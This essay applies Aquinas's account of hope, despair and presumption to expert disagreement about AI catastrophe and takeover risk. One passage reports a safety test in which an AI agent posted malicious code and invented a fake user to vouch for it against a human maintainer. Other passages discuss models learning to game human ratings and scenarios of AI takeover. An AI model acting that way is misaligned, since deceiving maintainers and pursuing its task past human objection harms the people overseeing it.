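# Hope as a virtue between despair and presumption in the face of AI risk

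## Hope, optimism and the idea of a virtue between two vices

To hope is to want something that may or may not happen and to keep the possibility in mind. In Christian ethics hope is also a virtue, which Saint Paul named alongside faith and charity. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, held that people can fail at it in two opposite ways, either by despairing, which means giving up a difficult good as out of reach, or by presuming, which means counting on the good without doing what it requires. Some modern philosophers have kept this structure without the theology. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because a number of the people who build and study AI think it could kill or disempower humanity, and some people are tempted to respond by giving up, others by assuming that things will sort themselves out. Few writers have described those reactions in Aquinas's terms.

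### Wanting something and thinking it possible

Most philosophers who write about hope today start by defining it as wanting something to happen and believing that it could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) calls this the standard account and gives two classic statements of it. J. P. Day wrote in 1969 that a person hopes for an outcome when she wishes for it and thinks it has "some degree of probability, however small". R. S. Downie's 1963 version also set an upper limit, including improbable outcomes but excluding certain ones.

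Hoping differs from wishing because it requires believing that the outcome is possible. People can wish they could fly, but they can't hope to, because they know it is impossible. Hoping also requires desire, whereas anyone can expect a tax bill without wanting one. People can hope about the past too, for instance that someone who has died did not suffer much. Philosophers still disagree about what kind of possibility hope requires. Downie thought bare logical possibility was too little, while Andrew Chignell leaves room for hoping for the physically impossible. But almost nobody sets a minimum probability, so on the standard account a person who gives humanity very poor odds against AI can still hope.

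Optimism is the belief that a good outcome is likely, so evidence can count against it. A patient may hope for a cure that he thinks would be close to a miracle, but if he were optimistic about it, he would be wrong about the odds. Pessimism is the belief that a bad outcome is likely, and a pessimist can still hope for a good one. The American pragmatist William James used "meliorism" for the position between optimism and pessimism, the view that the world's salvation is neither necessary nor impossible.

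Cardiff University's *On Hope and Despair (Part I)* (2024) illustrates the gap between hoping and feeling hopeful with a student who faces a surprise quiz after falling behind in the course. She can say without contradiction that she hopes to pass but doesn't feel hopeful that she will. The post concludes that people can hope for a thing and despair of it at the same time. That follows if "despair" means low spirits about the odds. In the older sense, a person despairs when she gives up on a good still worth pursuing because she treats it as unattainable. By that standard, the student is pessimistic but still hopes, and she would begin to despair if she stopped trying to pass.

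### Two prisoners

The main problem with the standard account is that hope and despair can rest on the same desire and the same belief. In the Dublin Review of Books' *Is Hope a Virtue?* (2026), the philosopher Julian Young describes two prisoners, Andy and Ben, who both want to escape and both put their chance of success at one in three. Andy thinks this is a real possibility, while Ben thinks it means almost certain failure. Andy hopes and Ben despairs, but the two-part definition doesn't distinguish them.

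So the definition needs another element, and philosophers disagree about what it is. Luc Bovens proposed mental imagery of the outcome. But Ben can picture life outside the walls as vividly as Andy does, and picturing it may be what torments him. Ariel Meirav, who pressed the problem in 2009, proposed that the difference lies in how a person sees whatever the outcome depends on beyond their control, such as nature, fate or God. Someone who sees that outside factor as good will hope, and someone who doesn't will despair. This account fits badly with hoping to win the lottery, which depends only on luck, and with hoping for justice under a government one knows to be unjust.

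Chignell argues that Andy and Ben differ in what they attend to, with Andy tending to focus on escape as possible and Ben on escape as improbable. Beatrice Han-Pile and Robert Stern, as Young reads them, give a similar account, in which Andy dwells on why the odds are as high as one in three and Ben on why they are no higher. This is the most useful of the proposals for thinking about AI, because two researchers could agree exactly on the risk and still differ as Andy and Ben do.

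It has a weakness. Schopenhauer complained in the nineteenth century that hope makes what we wish for look probable. The story stipulates that Andy's estimate stays at one in three, but a real prisoner who spends his days thinking about the tunnel may come to believe it is more likely to work than it is.

Attention alone is also not enough. Young points out that if Andy sat in his cell doing nothing, he would not count as hoping to escape. In the richer kind of hope that Philip Pettit calls substantial, the person acts as if the outcome were going to happen, or had a good chance. Adrienne Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually describe themselves that way. They take the odds as they are and judge them good enough to try. The difference matters in practice because a prisoner who acts as if the tunnel were safe may not prop the roof, while one who digs knowing the odds has good reason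 to.

Some philosophers, including Claudia Blöser, think that hope does not break down into parts and that it is a mistake to search for a missing ingredient. Still, Chignell's account of attention and Martin's account of action together give a workable definition. To hope is to want an outcome that one believes is possible but not certain, and to be disposed to attend to it and act on it as a possibility.

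### Courage, cowardice and rashness

Nothing so far shows that hope is good, and many ancient writers doubted that it was. The Athenian lawgiver Solon dwelt on empty hopes. Seneca, the Roman Stoic, thought that fear accompanies hope and that a wise person would be free of both. Thucydides saw dangers in hope but also its use against despair. We would expect such mixed views if people can hope too much or too little, and Greek ethics already had a model for virtues that lie between two opposite errors.

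The idea of a virtue between two vices comes from Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, a virtue of character is a settled disposition to feel and act well, which people acquire by practice, and a vice is a settled disposition to feel and act badly. Each virtue lies in a mean between too much and too little. The mean is the response the situation calls for, which need not be the halfway point. Courage concerns fear and confidence. The coward fears too much, and the rash man is too confident. The brave man is also afraid, but of the right things and to the right degree, and he stands his ground for the sake of something worth the danger. Aristotle adds that the rash are eager before the danger arrives but fall back once it does, whereas the brave are quiet beforehand and keen when the time comes.

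Aristotle connects hope with courage. He calls the coward "a despairing sort of person" and treats confidence as the mark of a hopeful disposition. But he does not count hopeful people as brave if they are confident only because they have been lucky so far.

Aristotle judges people by their dispositions rather than their feelings because nobody earns praise or blame simply for being afraid. Feelings often arise without being chosen. A safety researcher may lie awake one night sure that everything is lost and still go to work in the morning, while a colleague feels cheerful for years and does nothing. One night's mood is poor evidence of either person's character. A feeling can be misplaced, as fear of a harmless spider is, but saying so criticizes the fear and not yet the person. People show their character over many occasions, and they are partly answerable for it because practice forms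 it. Aquinas similarly thought people could have too much or too little of the ordinary passion of hope, and he did not call that passion a virtue.

Even if hope makes people calmer about AI or keeps them productive, that alone doesn't settle whether it is a virtue. Han-Pile and Stern hold that a virtue is good for the person who has it. Young replies that cunning and ruthlessness are good for Machiavelli's prince, but no one would call them virtues in the moral sense. On Aristotle's model, hope has to be the right response to the situation, and AI experts disagree about what the situation is.

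### How far apart the experts are

AI catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI. The technical problem behind the worry is alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things", as Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Developers train today's models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a model can learn to score well without acquiring the goals the raters had in mind. At the same event Paul Christiano, who helped invent that training method, described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's model, posted malicious code to a public site in pursuit of its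 task. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a false user to vouch for the code.

People who follow the subject often summarize their view of the danger as one number, P(doom), which is their credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, in AI catastrophe. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that the term is suddenly mainstream and suggests that people who use it are making the number up. The suggestion has some merit. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, quote Hinton offering 10% over twenty years as a reasonable figure to give governments, but also saying that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%.

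Their own view is close to the top of the range. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long worried about AI, and they believe that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. They also say that a forceful enough policy response could avert it. They are pessimistic about the present course but have not withdrawn, which shows that people can make a dire forecast without despairing.

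Christiano is less certain of the outcome and more worried about the near future. He heads the Alignment Research Center, used to run safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. He opened his Toronto lectures by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that people trying to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. His estimates of the risk depend partly on what people do. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says the coming year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers go full speed without precautions that would slow them down. *Christiano Puts Three-Year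 AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives his three-year figure as near 50% if the labs take no proactive steps.

Much depends on how soon very capable systems arrive. In the same week as the lectures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made their forecasts for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, much earlier. All of them now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%. In August, even the most bullish of them gave only even odds that the AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an evaluation group, that Anthropic's progress is running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.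 These figures are not probabilities of catastrophe, but the earlier dates make Lifland and colleagues more alarmed because they also think companies are not on track to align such a system.

Other informed people put the danger far lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that an expert panel, asked in May and June 2026, put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. A set of leading AI models, prompted in September, produced somewhat higher estimates of 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050.

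There are arguments for the low numbers. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, grants for argument's sake that machines might be superintelligent and want to take over. He says someone still has to explain how they would kill every human, and he has never seen anyone do it well. That is a fair demand of a forecast of extinction by 2030. It has less force against takeover in Christiano's sense, which could leave many people alive, though Marcus also doubts that machines will try to take power any time soon. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, relies on the gap between what AI agents can do and how reliably they do it. Waymo's driverless taxis became reliable inside small fenced areas before they spread, whereas companies release language-model agents that are very capable but much less reliable. Skorburg thinks this gap protects against a sudden takeover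 for now, but he also says it will eventually close, so his argument supports a low estimate of the risk this year better than a low estimate of the risk ten years from now.

The two camps are partly answering different questions, since one is estimating the chance of a takeover and the other the chance of mass death. But suppose both are right, so that there is a 10% chance of takeover within a year and a 0.3% chance by 2030 that AI kills a tenth of humanity. Then at most about 3 in 100 takeovers could be that deadly, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's remark about many people dying, so the disagreement looks real. Some of it may come from timing, because the panel answered months before the autumn's evidence of faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found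 that AI experts had expected progress to be too slow, and that superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, had done worse. That is a reason to raise the low estimates a little, though it's unclear by how much, since a person can be wrong about what AI will be able to do and still be right that it won't kill a tenth of humanity.

Meanwhile, people have to decide whether to work at an AI lab or campaign against it, and whether to plan for the 2040s at all. They can't wait for the experts to agree, and no character trait will let them work out which estimate is correct. What character suits people who must act under such disagreement?

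## Aquinas on hope, despair and presumption

Aquinas was most concerned with hope for eternal happiness with God. He took it on faith that everyone alive could still reach it, so he never had to ask what to hope for when experts disagree about the odds, as they do about AI risk. But he based his account of that hope on an account of hoping in general, with examples that include soldiers, physicians, drunkards and dogs, and he described precisely the ways people hope wrongly.

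Both accounts are in Aquinas's *Summa Theologica* (English edition, 1947), a theology textbook. On each question he gives the objections to his view, then his answer, then his replies to the objections. Some of his best remarks on hope are in the replies.

### What people can hope for

Aquinas starts with hope as a passion, by which he means a movement of the appetites that humans share with animals. He writes that a dog does not chase a hare it sees far away, because it has no hope of catching it, but does chase one that is near.

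In *Question 40. The irascible passions, and first, of hope and despair* (New Advent), Aquinas says that anything a person can hope for has four features. It must be good, or the person would fear it. It must be in the future, because people enjoy what they already have instead of hoping for it. It must be difficult to get, because people may want trifles they can easily get, but they don't hope for them. And it must be possible, or the person would despair of it. Aquinas calls such a thing an arduous good. Scholars disagree about exactly what "arduous" means. Grasso (2026), in *Going Further Together*, takes it to cover things that are hard to attain but important enough to be worth the extra effort.

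This definition is narrower than the one most philosophers use today, because it excludes hopes about the past and requires that the thing hoped for be difficult. Aquinas needs difficulty to explain why hope helps people act. People pay attention when they think a thing is difficult, and they don't slacken when they also think it is possible. He considers the objection that hope makes people feel secure and that secure people grow careless. He replies that security makes people careless only so far as it makes the thing seem less difficult, and to that extent they also hope less. On this view, complacency is a lack of hope rather than an excess of it, because a complacent person no longer sees the difficulty that hope requires.

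Aquinas uses "possible" to mean possible for a particular person, through either that person's own powers or someone else's. Bobier (2019), in *Revisiting Aquinas on the Passion of Despair*, gives the example of hoping to reach a mountain top by midday. If he sprained his ankle, he would despair of it, even though the mountain had not changed. When the power belongs to someone else, Aquinas says that we "await" the good, and he derives the Latin word for this, *exspectare*, from keeping one's eyes on another. Most hopes about AI are of this second kind, because nobody can keep humanity safe from it alone.

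Aquinas also saw that people can have bad reasons for hope. Experience gives people hope when it makes them more capable or shows them that something they thought impossible can be done, though it can also show them the opposite. But inexperience gives people hope too, because young people who have met few obstacles easily think things are possible. So do drunk people, who overlook dangers and their own shortcomings.

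### Why the feeling is not a virtue

Hope as a passion can hardly be a virtue if drunkards are full of it. Aquinas takes from Aristotle the idea that a virtue makes both a person and her actions good. A passion is morally neutral in itself and becomes good or bad depending on whether it agrees with reason. The hope that Aquinas counts as a virtue is a settled habit of the will. People acquire courage by practice, but God gives them this hope by grace. The passion and the virtue are still connected, as Robert Miner points out in *Thomas Aquinas on the Passions*, since virtues perfect the same powers that people exercise in their passions.

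In *Of Hope, Considered In Itself*, the question that opens his treatment of the virtue, Aquinas explains why this habit is good. He compares human acts to a coat, which is good if it is neither too big nor too small for its measure. Human acts have two measures, reason and God. Someone who hopes for eternal happiness with God's help relies on God, so her act reaches the higher of the two. Because the argument depends entirely on who the helper is, it would not show that hope is a virtue when it relies on a helper who might fail.

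Aquinas quotes the prophet Jeremiah's curse on anyone who trusts in man, but he rules out hoping in a human being only as the first source of happiness. He allows people to hope in one another as secondary helpers, and he notes that we blame those whom nobody can trust to help.

Theological hope does not fit between two vices as simply as Aristotle's virtues do. Aquinas considers the objection that hope cannot be a theological virtue because it is a mean between presumption and despair, and theological virtues are not means between vices. He replies that nobody can trust too much in God's help, so hope has no mean with regard to God. There can be a mean in the things a person trusts to obtain, because she may presume on what is beyond her capability or despair of what is within it. Michael Lamb, a contemporary political theorist, has drawn on this part of Aquinas for a democratic version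 of the virtue. People can trust too much in finite helpers, such as a government or a company, so Aristotle's ordinary mean applies again when the object of hope is something other than God.

Rebecca Konyndyk DeYoung's *The Roots of Despair* (2015) describes presumption and despair as "false rest", and stresses that they are not simply more and less of the same thing, even when the hope is in God. Aquinas thinks of human beings as travellers who have not yet arrived. The hopeful person keeps moving, while the presumptuous person behaves as if she had already arrived and the despairing person as if the road had closed for good. DeYoung gives the example of two wives, one who decides that her husband is stuck with her whatever she does, and another who decides that her marriage was doomed from the start. Neither puts any effort into the marriage, so an observer can't always tell from someone's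 inaction which vice she has.

### How people come to despair

Aquinas holds that people who despair still want a good but withdraw from it because they think they cannot attain it. He decides when despair is a sin by a general rule that an appetite is good when it follows a true judgement and bad when it follows a false one. Since he believes that God pardons sinners who repent, he concludes that a sinner who gives up on pardon follows a false judgement, and that this despair is a sin.

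Under this rule, Aquinas holds that a physician who despairs of healing a patient, or a man who despairs of ever becoming rich, does not sin if the thing is beyond his natural capacity or not due to come to him. Aquinas calls these innocent cases "despair" too. In the narrower sense, in which the good is still worth pursuing, the physician hasn't despaired, because he has only recognized a limit.

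A person can despair without holding any false general belief. She may be sure that the Church can forgive sins and yet feel that she herself, in her state, has no hope of pardon. Aquinas compares her to someone who believes that fornication is a mortal sin but chooses it anyway because it looks good to him at that moment. Both hold a correct general view but misjudge the particular case, because a habit or passion has corrupted their estimate of it. This distinction helps with the two prisoners, Andy and Ben, who agree that the chance of escape is one in three. Aquinas didn't discuss such a pair, but he could say that Ben's general estimate is sound but that Ben is wrong to treat his own escape as impossible.

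He also explains how that happens. People full of sorrow, he says, think mainly of sad things and don't easily think of great and joyful ones unless they make a great effort to turn their thoughts elsewhere. This is close to the modern proposal that hoping and despairing people differ in what they attend to, except that Aquinas also names sorrow as the cause.

Aquinas thinks despair usually comes from acedia, which English translators call sloth. He describes two ways to stop hoping for a good. A person may no longer find it great or attractive, which he attributes mostly to lust, because people absorbed in bodily pleasures lose their taste for spiritual things. Or she may still think it great but believe that neither she nor anyone else can obtain it for her. He attributes this to acedia, a sadness so heavy that she thinks she will never rise to any good. Since hope is above all about what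 is possible, he connects despair more closely with acedia than with lust.

DeYoung defines acedia, or sloth, as resistance to the demands of a relationship with God, which is different from ordinary laziness. The slothful person feels sorrow at a good she already shares in because of what it would require of her over a lifetime. The monks of the Egyptian desert knew the condition well. One of them, Evagrius, described a monk who feels that the day is fifty hours long, keeps looking out of the window to see how far the sun has moved, and starts to think that he could please God just as well somewhere else. The remedy was to stay in his cell.

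Aquinas adopted the sixth-century pope Gregory the Great's list of the vices that grow out of acedia, which includes despair. DeYoung arranges these vices as stages. At first the person avoids what the relationship requires of her, either by neglecting ordinary duties or by shrinking from anything harder. Or she distracts herself, sometimes by keeping extremely busy with work or even charity so that she doesn't have to think. The philosopher Josef Pieper, whom DeYoung quotes, traced the overwork of his own time to acedia. If people keep confronting the person with what she is avoiding, she comes to resent them and then to hate the thing itself. The last stage is despair, when she has cut herself off and no longer wants a way back.

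DeYoung herself raises a difficulty with this account. Aquinas says that people despair of a good because they think it impossible, but her despairing person refuses God's help, which must be available to be refused, and this suggests that the good is possible. She answers that the refusal itself makes the good impossible. She imagines a child with a thousand-piece jigsaw puzzle who won't let a parent help. The child can't finish it alone, so she is right that finishing it is impossible for her, but only because she refuses help.

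DeYoung acknowledges that she supplies much of this account, since Aquinas wrote very little on despair as a vice and "at best sketches in outline" what she fills in. It fits people who drift away from a commitment over years better than people overwhelmed by grief or guilt in a week. She treats the sudden kind of despair as easier to cure, because passions pass. For the hardened kind, she has only modest suggestions. A community may keep people engaged in practices they no longer believe in, a crisis may shake them, or they may get bored with despair. Aquinas also holds that people united by love can hope for one another as they hope for themselves, and DeYoung thinks this may be better than anything she has proposed. All of this suggests that the time to act is early, when a person is still only avoiding things.

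### Two ways to presume

Aquinas calls presumption a disordered hope. It takes two forms, because a good may be possible through one's own power or through God's. In *Presumption*, the question he devotes to it, the first form is striving for something beyond one's own power as if it were within reach. The second is expecting from God something that even God's mercy does not include, such as forgiveness without repentance or glory without merit. The second is graver because it belittles God, while the first only exaggerates one's own power. Aquinas counts the second form as a sin against the Holy Spirit because the person disdains the help that would have called him back from sinning.

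The two forms also have different roots. Aquinas traces overreaching to vainglory, the desire for others' admiration. People who want great glory attempt things beyond their powers, especially new things, because people admire those more. He traces counting on God's mercy to pride. The person thinks so highly of himself that he can't imagine God punishing him or shutting him out. He is also thinking wishfully. Aquinas observes that when we want something very much, we suppose we can easily get it through others, even if it is impossible.

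Grasso relabels the two forms as prideful and slothful presumption. A prideful traveller refuses help on the road, and a slothful one sits down and expects God to carry him to the end. Grasso finds a similar pair in the work of the contemporary philosopher Victoria McGeer, who contrasts "willful" hope, which depends too much on one's own agency, with "wishful" hope, which leaves the work to others. Grasso's labels describe well how each person behaves, but they are misleading about Aquinas's view of the causes, because Aquinas says the form Grasso calls slothful is rooted in pride.

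Aquinas calls a sinner presumptuous if he expects forgiveness while intending to keep sinning. In his view, someone who sins hoping for pardon but plans to stop and repent is not presumptuous, and his hope even makes the sin lighter, because his will is less firmly set on it. The distinction is generous, given how easily people plan to reform later, but it rightly places the fault in expecting mercy without meaning to meet its condition, which is repentance.

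### Fear, and why despair is worse

Aquinas thinks presumption is opposed to fear, but more directly to hope. It conflicts with fear because a man who expects to escape punishment has nothing to be afraid of. To explain its relation to hope, Aquinas quotes Augustine's remark that some vices resemble virtues deceptively, as cunning resembles prudence. Presumption resembles hope in this way because the hopeful and the presumptuous person both move towards a good and rely on God for it. The presumptuous person, however, does so in a disordered way.

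Aquinas says that moderate fear makes people take advice and work with more care, as Miller (2011) notes in *Aquinas on the Passion of Despair*. A person who feels no fear about a difficult good has lost a reason to do either. By the same reasoning, some fear about AI doesn't show that someone's hope is flawed, and may be a sign that it is sound.

Aquinas nevertheless considers presumption a lesser sin than despair. He argues that mercy belongs to God's own nature, whereas God punishes only because of our sins, so someone who expects too much mercy is less mistaken about God than someone who expects none. He also considers despair very dangerous, though unbelief and hatred of God are worse in themselves, because hope draws people away from evil and towards good. When they give up hope, they "rush headlong into sin" and abandon good works.

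Neither argument settles the ranking for someone who leaves God out. A disease or a badly designed machine has no natural leaning towards mercy, so expecting too much luck from it is no smaller a mistake than expecting too little. When Aquinas calls despair more dangerous, he is comparing it with unbelief and hatred, not with presumption. The presumptuous man, who expects glory without merit, also stops doing good works. If DeYoung's two wives end up neglecting their marriages equally, it's hard to see why one is in more danger than the other, unless it's easier to make the presumptuous one see her mistake.

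### Aiming at great things

The form of presumption in which people overrate themselves is opposed to magnanimity, which Aquinas treats as a separate virtue from hope. He uses the word to mean aiming at great things in proportion to one's real powers, rather than in the modern sense of generosity to a rival. A magnanimous person relies on what she can do herself, while a person with theological hope relies on another's help to attain the good she hopes for.

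Pusillanimity, or smallness of soul, lies on the other side of magnanimity from presumption and is easy to mistake for modesty. A pusillanimous person avoids great things that she could do because she is afraid of failing, whereas a presumptuous person attempts what she can't do. DeYoung, who notes that pusillanimity is listed among the vices that arise from acedia, suggests that people may fall into it by dwelling on their own inadequacy and forgetting the help available to them.

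A person can have great ambitions and still keep the mean between these vices. In *Of The Mean Of Virtue*, Aquinas quotes Aristotle as saying that the magnanimous man goes to the extreme in the size of what he attempts but keeps the mean in how he goes about it. So the size of an aim doesn't show whether someone is presuming; we would also have to know what that person can do. For example, a mathematician who sets out to solve the alignment problem might be magnanimous, while someone without the training who announces the same project is probably presumptuous.

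According to Bobier, Aquinas holds that two virtues regulate the passion of hope. Humility restrains it when people hope for what is beyond them, and magnanimity prompts it when great honour is at stake and they hold back. Neither virtue requires a divine helper, so a reader without religious beliefs can draw on both. DeYoung says that magnanimity is the closest Aquinas comes to a natural virtue of hope. But magnanimity governs only what a person can do by her own power, so it offers little guidance on how far to rely on others, which is a large gap if the hope is for something that no individual can bring about.

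### Whether it is ever right to despair

Philosophers who study Aquinas disagree about whether despair, understood as a passion rather than a sin, can ever be a fitting response. Aquinas says that all eleven basic passions are morally neutral in themselves, but Miller thinks he is wrong about despair. Miller argues that anger can serve justice, and hatred of sin can lead someone to reform, because some love or hope lies underneath. Despair destroys hope, so a person who feels it can do nothing with it. His evidence is that people stop trying when they despair. A student who realizes that he can't pass stops studying, and a chess player resigns when she can no longer win. He also cites a passage in which Aquinas says that an evil with no visible escape can leave a person stupefied.

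Aquinas discusses an apparent counterexample, the soldier who fights harder because he can't retreat. Miller replies that the soldier fights because he still hopes to hurt the enemy, and that if he had lost all hope he would sit down and wait to die.

Froula (2015), in *Aquinas on the Moral Neutrality of the Passion of Despair*, answers that Miller has misunderstood Aquinas's claim that passions are morally neutral. Aquinas means that a passion, considered simply as a movement that animals also have, is not yet the kind of thing that can be moral or immoral. This is consistent with envy always being wrong in a human being who consents to it. Froula also points out that Miller's harshest quotations about despair come from the discussion of the sin, not the passion. He adds that despair sometimes does people good. He imagines a starving man under a tall apple tree who can't reach the best apple,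 at the top, without risking his life, but can reach others. The man ought to despair of the best apple and eat one of the others. Similarly, a cheetah that never gave up on an antelope it couldn't catch would die of heat exhaustion.

Bobier adds that some people would be better off despairing, such as a stalker who hopes that a celebrity will come to love him, or a gambler who spends his family's money on lottery tickets. He also thinks that Miller has misread the story of the soldier, because Aquinas tells it to show that hope leads to action even when despair seems to be the cause. The soldier despairs of getting away while hoping for revenge. People despair of particular things, and someone who has lost hope of winning a game may still hope to win the series, or to have a good dinner.

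Froula and Bobier have the stronger argument, and the case of the physician who may blamelessly despair of his patient supports them. But in all their examples there is something else to want. The starving man has other apples, and the cheetah will see another antelope. The paralysis Miller describes is more plausible when many of a person's other hopes depend on the good she despairs of, as they do with human survival. A researcher can abandon a failed technique for controlling AI and work on a better one, much as Froula's starving man does. It's much less clear what she would turn to if she gave up on survival, although even then she might want to spend the remaining years well.

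Froula's defence also applies only when the despair follows a true judgement that the good is out of reach or not worth what it would take to attain. Miner, quoted by Bobier, says that for any particular finite good it is always possible that despair is legitimate. Aquinas thought salvation was different because he believed God had revealed that it stays open to everyone still alive. There is no similar revelation about AI, so anyone who accuses another person of despairing about it first has to show that the good outcome is still possible.

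## Making the theological virtue secular

Aquinas could call hope a virtue because it relies on God, whose help he believed never fails. Di Ceglie (2025), in *Thomas Aquinas and the Certainty of Hope*, emphasizes that this kind of hope is certain. For Aquinas, the certainty concerns God's power and mercy. A person can still lose heaven by sinning, so her salvation is unsettled enough to hope for, but she has reason to doubt only herself.

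Someone who hopes without God also has to doubt her helpers, and she can trust them too much. Patients depend on surgeons who may be tired, and people who hope that AI will turn out well depend on companies and governments that may be careless or wrong. What she hopes for also changes. Aquinas thought eternal happiness was the best thing anyone could want, so wanting it could never be a mistake. But worldly goods compete with one another, and some people hope for wicked things.

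The philosopher Josef Pieper concluded that "hope is either a theological virtue or not a virtue at all". Milona, in *Discovering the Virtue of Hope*, finds this puzzling. If a virtue governs how well people hope for heaven, we would expect some virtue to govern their hopes for their children and careers too. Some Christians also see hope as a worldly virtue. Willa Swenson-Lengyel, a Protestant who contributed to *The Virtue of Hope*, a collection edited by Nancy Snow, thinks that doubting one's salvation is a flaw in faith, much as doubting a partner's fidelity is a flaw in a relationship. She therefore takes the hope that the Bible praises to be the hope a person needs in order to become who she ought to be, rather than hope for salvation.

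An essay in the New Statesman (2022) treats hope as an Aristotelian mean between excess and deficiency. People hope too much when they overestimate the odds or refuse to give up on something too unlikely to be worth hoping for. They hope too little when they underestimate their chances or pass up a risk worth taking. Either way, the mistake can be about how likely something is or about what to do given the odds. Philosophers who have tried to describe hope as a secular virtue disagree about which kind of mistake is the vice.

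### Theological hope or magnanimity

Magnanimity looks like the natural predecessor of a secular virtue of hope, since it doesn't require God and lies between two vices. G. Scott Gravlee's reading of Aristotle's ethics, quoted in *The Primacy of Hope* (Woolfrey, 2016), offers some support, since it holds that hope underlies the confidence of both brave and high-minded (magnanimous) people.

But magnanimity comes with ideas about greatness, honour and desert, which is one reason Milona leaves it aside. A father who hopes that his daughter will get over an illness isn't aiming at anything great. Béatrice Han-Pile's *Hope and Agency* raises a more serious difficulty. It argues that people hope only for what they think they can't bring about by themselves. A healthy person doesn't hope to pick up a cup of tea, because she knows she can, though she might if her arm had just come out of a cast.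 A runner can hope to win a race, because however hard he trains he can't make sure of winning. If Han-Pile is right, people who hope always depend partly on something they don't control, while magnanimity covers only what they can do themselves.

For that reason the secular virtue takes its basic structure from theological hope, in which a person wants a difficult good and relies on help to get it. It takes the mean from magnanimity and the other moral virtues. Some scholars would object that this conflates two things Aquinas kept apart. On a common reading, which Milona attributes to Robert Miner and Michael Lamb, theological hope is an act of relying on God for what people can't otherwise achieve, rather than an improved form of the ordinary passion of hope, which aims at earthly goods within their power. That contrast is hard to reconcile with Aquinas's remark that people "await" some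 goods from others. A secular philosopher can't make much use of the contrast anyway, because so many earthly hopes depend on other people.

Augustine, whom Aquinas often quotes, is easier to adapt. In *Between Presumption and Despair* (2018), Lamb argues that Augustine encouraged people to hope for worldly goods as long as they ordered those hopes rightly and avoided both vices. Lamb suggests that citizens of different beliefs could hope together for civic peace. But Augustine wanted earthly hopes to serve a hope for God. In a sermon that Milona quotes, he warned people not to set their heart's joy on worldly goods, "in case when they collapse we should be buried in the ruins".

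### Relying on other people

Lamb (2016) had already worked out a secular virtue of hope on Aquinas's model in *Aquinas and the Virtues of Hope*. He starts from a historian's warning that unwarranted optimism and unwarranted pessimism both endanger democracy. He thinks the usual vocabulary makes it hard to see what could help against them, so he borrows Aquinas's. In his version, citizens hope for democratic goods instead of heaven and rely on each other instead of God for help. The virtue enables them to respond properly to difficulties that tempt them to presume or despair. Hoping *in* people this way differs from hoping *that* something will happen. Someone may hope that a bill passes while expecting nothing good of the legislators, but hoping in them means counting on them to do their part.

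A scholar of democratic virtues, writing in The Conversation in 2022, describes these vices in the United States. Presumptuous citizens assume that American democracy will survive this crisis as it survived others. They deny both that preserving it is difficult and that they are responsible for doing so, and they leave the problem to those in power. Despairing citizens think that nobody can solve it.

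The article's evidence for presumption is that most Americans say democracy is in crisis but still vote much as they did before. That is weak evidence, because people who had despaired might also vote as before, and so might people who thought they were already voting to protect democracy.

In the *Epilogue* (2011) to his book *Hope*, the philosopher Stan van Hooft separates hope from hopefulness and gives each its own vices. People with too little hope fall into resignation, or in worse cases despair, because they lack the confidence to start anything whose success they can't guarantee. People with too little hopefulness are cynical and don't believe that their projects are worth the effort and risk. Too much hopefulness becomes naivety, which means trusting others and expecting good things without seeing any risks, and this can develop into fantasy. Too much hope becomes presumption, in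 which people set their hopes beyond what can happen, leave it to others to bring about and don't commit themselves to doing anything.

Van Hooft's separation of cynicism from despair is useful, because a cynic may think something is achievable and still not bother to pursue it. His definition of presumption is less successful. Aquinas distinguished people who overreach from people who expect God to do everything, and someone who wears herself out attempting the impossible has not left the work to anyone else. Leaving the work to others is not always a fault, either. Katie Stockdale, who writes on the politics of hope, gives the example of a single Black mother who works several jobs to feed her children and has no time to campaign for racial equality. She can still hope for it without presuming. Expecting others to act seems to be a vice only in people who could do some of the work and don't.

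Han-Pile and Stern (2024), in *Is Hope a Secular Virtue?*, also place hope between two vices, but for them the excess is unwarranted optimism. The complaint that hope makes people gullible goes back to Plato. They reply that a skilled hoper knows the difference between hoping for something and expecting it without good grounds.

Unwarranted optimism and presumption are easy to confuse, but people can have one without the other. Suppose two neighbours live behind a levee. One wrongly believes that it will almost certainly hold, but spends her weekends filling sandbags in case it doesn't. The other correctly thinks it has an even chance of holding, but leaves the sandbags to her. She is too optimistic, but he is the one we would blame, because he is counting on a good without doing what it requires. So presumption is the better name for the vice. Unwarranted optimism is a mistaken belief that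 often leads to it, since people who are sure the levee will hold usually stay at home. Philippa Foot, who included hope in her list of virtues in 1978, thought that each virtue corrects a temptation. According to Marvin's review of the debate, the only temptation she assigned to hope was despair, so hope as she described it would not correct the man's presumption.

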